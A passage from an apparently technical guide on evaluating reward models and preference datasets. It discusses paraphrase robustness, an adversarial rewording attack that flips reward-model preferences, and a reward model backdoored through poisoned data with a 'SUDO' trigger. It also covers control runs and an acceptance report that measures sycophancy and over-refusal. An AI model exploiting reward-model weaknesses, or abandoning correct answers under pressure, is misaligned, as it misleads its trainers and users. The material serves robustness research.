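The precise instructions domain has only 160 prompts, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of nearly eight points. In the domain that tests facts, some of the wrong answers come from a language model instructed to make subtle errors. A reward model trained on damaged copies may do better on these than on mistakes that models make naturally.

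The benchmark predicts a reward model's usefulness much better for choosing among responses than for reinforcement learning. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses that each model picked out of 16. In reinforcement learning, reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 trained similarly good policies. Some with higher scores trained worse policies because they started from a different model than the policy or had learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model.

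### Changing the words but not the meaning

A reward model can score well on a benchmark by using shortcuts that happen to work there. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by changing RewardBench in 28 ways, such as paraphrasing text, adding extra quotation marks and renaming variables in code.

In the benchmark's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always put the final answer in a box and the wrong one always put it under a heading, so a reward model could pick the correct solution by its format alone. When the researchers swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%.

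They then trained a reward model to give a response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ similar scores, using the loss

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

where $s$ is the score in the training data and $\alpha$, set to 10, controls how much consistency matters. The table shows accuracy before and after the changes, in percent.

| RewardBench subset | Ordinary model, before | Ordinary model, after | Trained on paraphrases, before | Trained on paraphrases, after |
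|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

Training on paraphrases made the reward model less sensitive to other changes too. It reduced accuracy somewhat on the original questions, and the model was still slightly worse on safety after the changes. When each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, a judge more often preferred the picks of the model trained on paraphrases.

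These are fixed changes that anyone could apply. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) instead searches for the most damaging changes. The search finds the five tokens in each response that most affect the reward, uses GPT-4o to reword them without changing the meaning, and repeats this up to 15 times, stopping early if the reward model's preference reverses. On Anthropic's dialogue data, it reversed between 31% and 53% of the preferences that four reward models had got right (41% for the 8B Skywork model).

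The result shows how easily an optimiser could exploit a reward model, but ordinary rewording would reverse far fewer preferences. The Skywork model ranked only 62% of the pairs correctly before the attack, so it may have preferred many of the correct responses only narrowly. A second attack, which added a warning to the good response and praise to the bad one, reversed 27% to 76% of correct preferences. However, adding a warning that a good answer is harmful arguably makes the answer worse.

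One of the four reward models had a backdoor deliberately planted through poisoned training data. Putting the word "SUDO" in the prompt reversed 92.5% of its correct preferences. Without that word, it ranked first of the four in accuracy on the dialogue data.

### Control runs for the policy

The trained policy and the starting checkpoint need the same tests of capability, safety and sycophancy. The capability tests should include subjects outside the dataset. Safety tests should count both harmful requests answered and harmless requests refused, because a policy can improve on either by getting worse on the other. The "Are you sure?" test for sycophancy works here too.

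Comparing the trained model only with its starting checkpoint may not be enough. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.1 on four chat benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with an older reward model raised this to 31.6, but supervised fine-tuning alone reached 33.2. With the new 8B reward model, reinforcement learning reached 40.9.

Other runs can show what caused a change:

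| Run | What it separates |
|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | What training changed from what the policy could already do |
| Same pairs, random labels | The effect of the labels from other effects of training |
| Same pairs, reversed labels | A preference for the chosen responses from any change that occurs in either direction |
| Same pairs, human labels | The source of the labels from the choice of responses |

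In the random run, a coin toss decides each label once, before training. On average, the policy's loss is the same as if every pair were labelled a tie. DPO starts with equal implicit rewards for both responses, so training is unlikely to move the policy in any consistent direction. If the policy's score still rises, the cause may be noise, memorised labels or the selection of the best checkpoint.

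Full random-label runs seem to be rare in published work. *SAFER* includes a smaller version, in which some labels were flipped at random. The flips barely affected safety but cut chat accuracy by about five points, which shows why one test isn't enough.

Reversing the labels is more informative when they have a strong effect, as it did for Olmo 3's fixed pairs, where it turned a large rise in sycophancy into a fall. If $s_0$ is the starting score, $s_+$ the score with the real labels and $s_-$ the score with reversed ones, a rough way to divide up the change is

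$$\text{label effect}=\frac{s_+-s_-}{2},\qquad \text{shared effect}=\frac{s_++s_-}{2}-s_0$$

Suppose a policy scores 61.0 before training, 65.5 after training with the real labels and 57.8 after training with reversed ones. The label effect is 3.9 points and the shared effect is 0.7, so the labels account for most of the improvement. This split is approximate, because learning to do something may be easier than learning to avoid it.

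The human-labelled run should use the same prompts, responses and number of pairs as the model-labelled run. If people wrote new responses or labelled a larger set, those changes could also affect the results. At 67 cents a label, human labels for 5,000 pairs cost about $3,350. When human and model labels mostly agree, the two runs will probably differ only slightly, so measuring the difference takes several repeats.

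All runs need the same training settings and the same rule for choosing a checkpoint. Picking the best of 18 checkpoints for the main run but the last one for each control would make the dataset look better than it is.

### A worked acceptance report

A hypothetical team made 20,000 pairs of answers to school science questions. A judge labelled 12,000 pairs of answers sampled from the policy, and each of the other 8,000 pairs consists of a correct answer and a damaged copy of it. The team set its thresholds before seeing any results and ran each training experiment three times.

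| Check | Result | Threshold | Reason for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agreement on 400 pairs | 83%, margin 79–87% | Lower end at least 75% | If checkers are right 85% of the time, 75% agreement implies that about 86% of labels are correct |
| Agreement by type of pair | Judged 76%, damaged 94% | Each at least 70% | A good average can hide a bad group |
| Duplicates and benchmark overlaps | None left | None | They inflate test scores |
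| Guessing the label from style alone | 58% correct | At most 60% | Guessing gives 50%, and some style differences reflect quality |
| Reward model's loss of accuracy after paraphrasing | 3 points | At most 5 | Wu and colleagues' ordinary reward model lost 5 points on paraphrased chat |
| Policy's science score | 61.0 to 65.5 | Gain of at least 2 | Repeated runs differ by about 1 point |
| Science score with random labels | 61.4 | At least 2 below the real labels | A smaller gap would mean that the labels added little |
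| Science score with reversed labels | 57.8 | Below 61.0 | Reversed labels should do harm |
| Human labels on 5,000 pairs | 63.6, against 63.1 with the team's labels | Gap of at most 1 | This is the usual difference between runs |
| Harmful requests answered | 6% to 7% | Rise of at most 2 points | A test with 1,000 requests can't reliably detect less |
| Harmless requests refused | 4% to 5% | Rise of at most 2 points | Same as above |
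| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 12% to 19% | Rise of at most 3 points | A test with 1,000 questions can't reliably detect less |

The dataset passes every check except the last. The policy gives in 12% of the time when trained with random labels and 7% with reversed labels, so the labels are responsible for this behavior. A policy trained on 8,000 judged pairs gives in 18% of the time, compared with 12% for one trained on the 8,000 damaged copies, which suggests that the judge's choices are the cause.

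The team withholds the judged pairs until a different judge has relabelled them. It repeats all the policy tests on the damaged copies with new questions, because the old questions influenced the decision to keep those copies. The damaged copies pass, and the team releases those 8,000 pairs.
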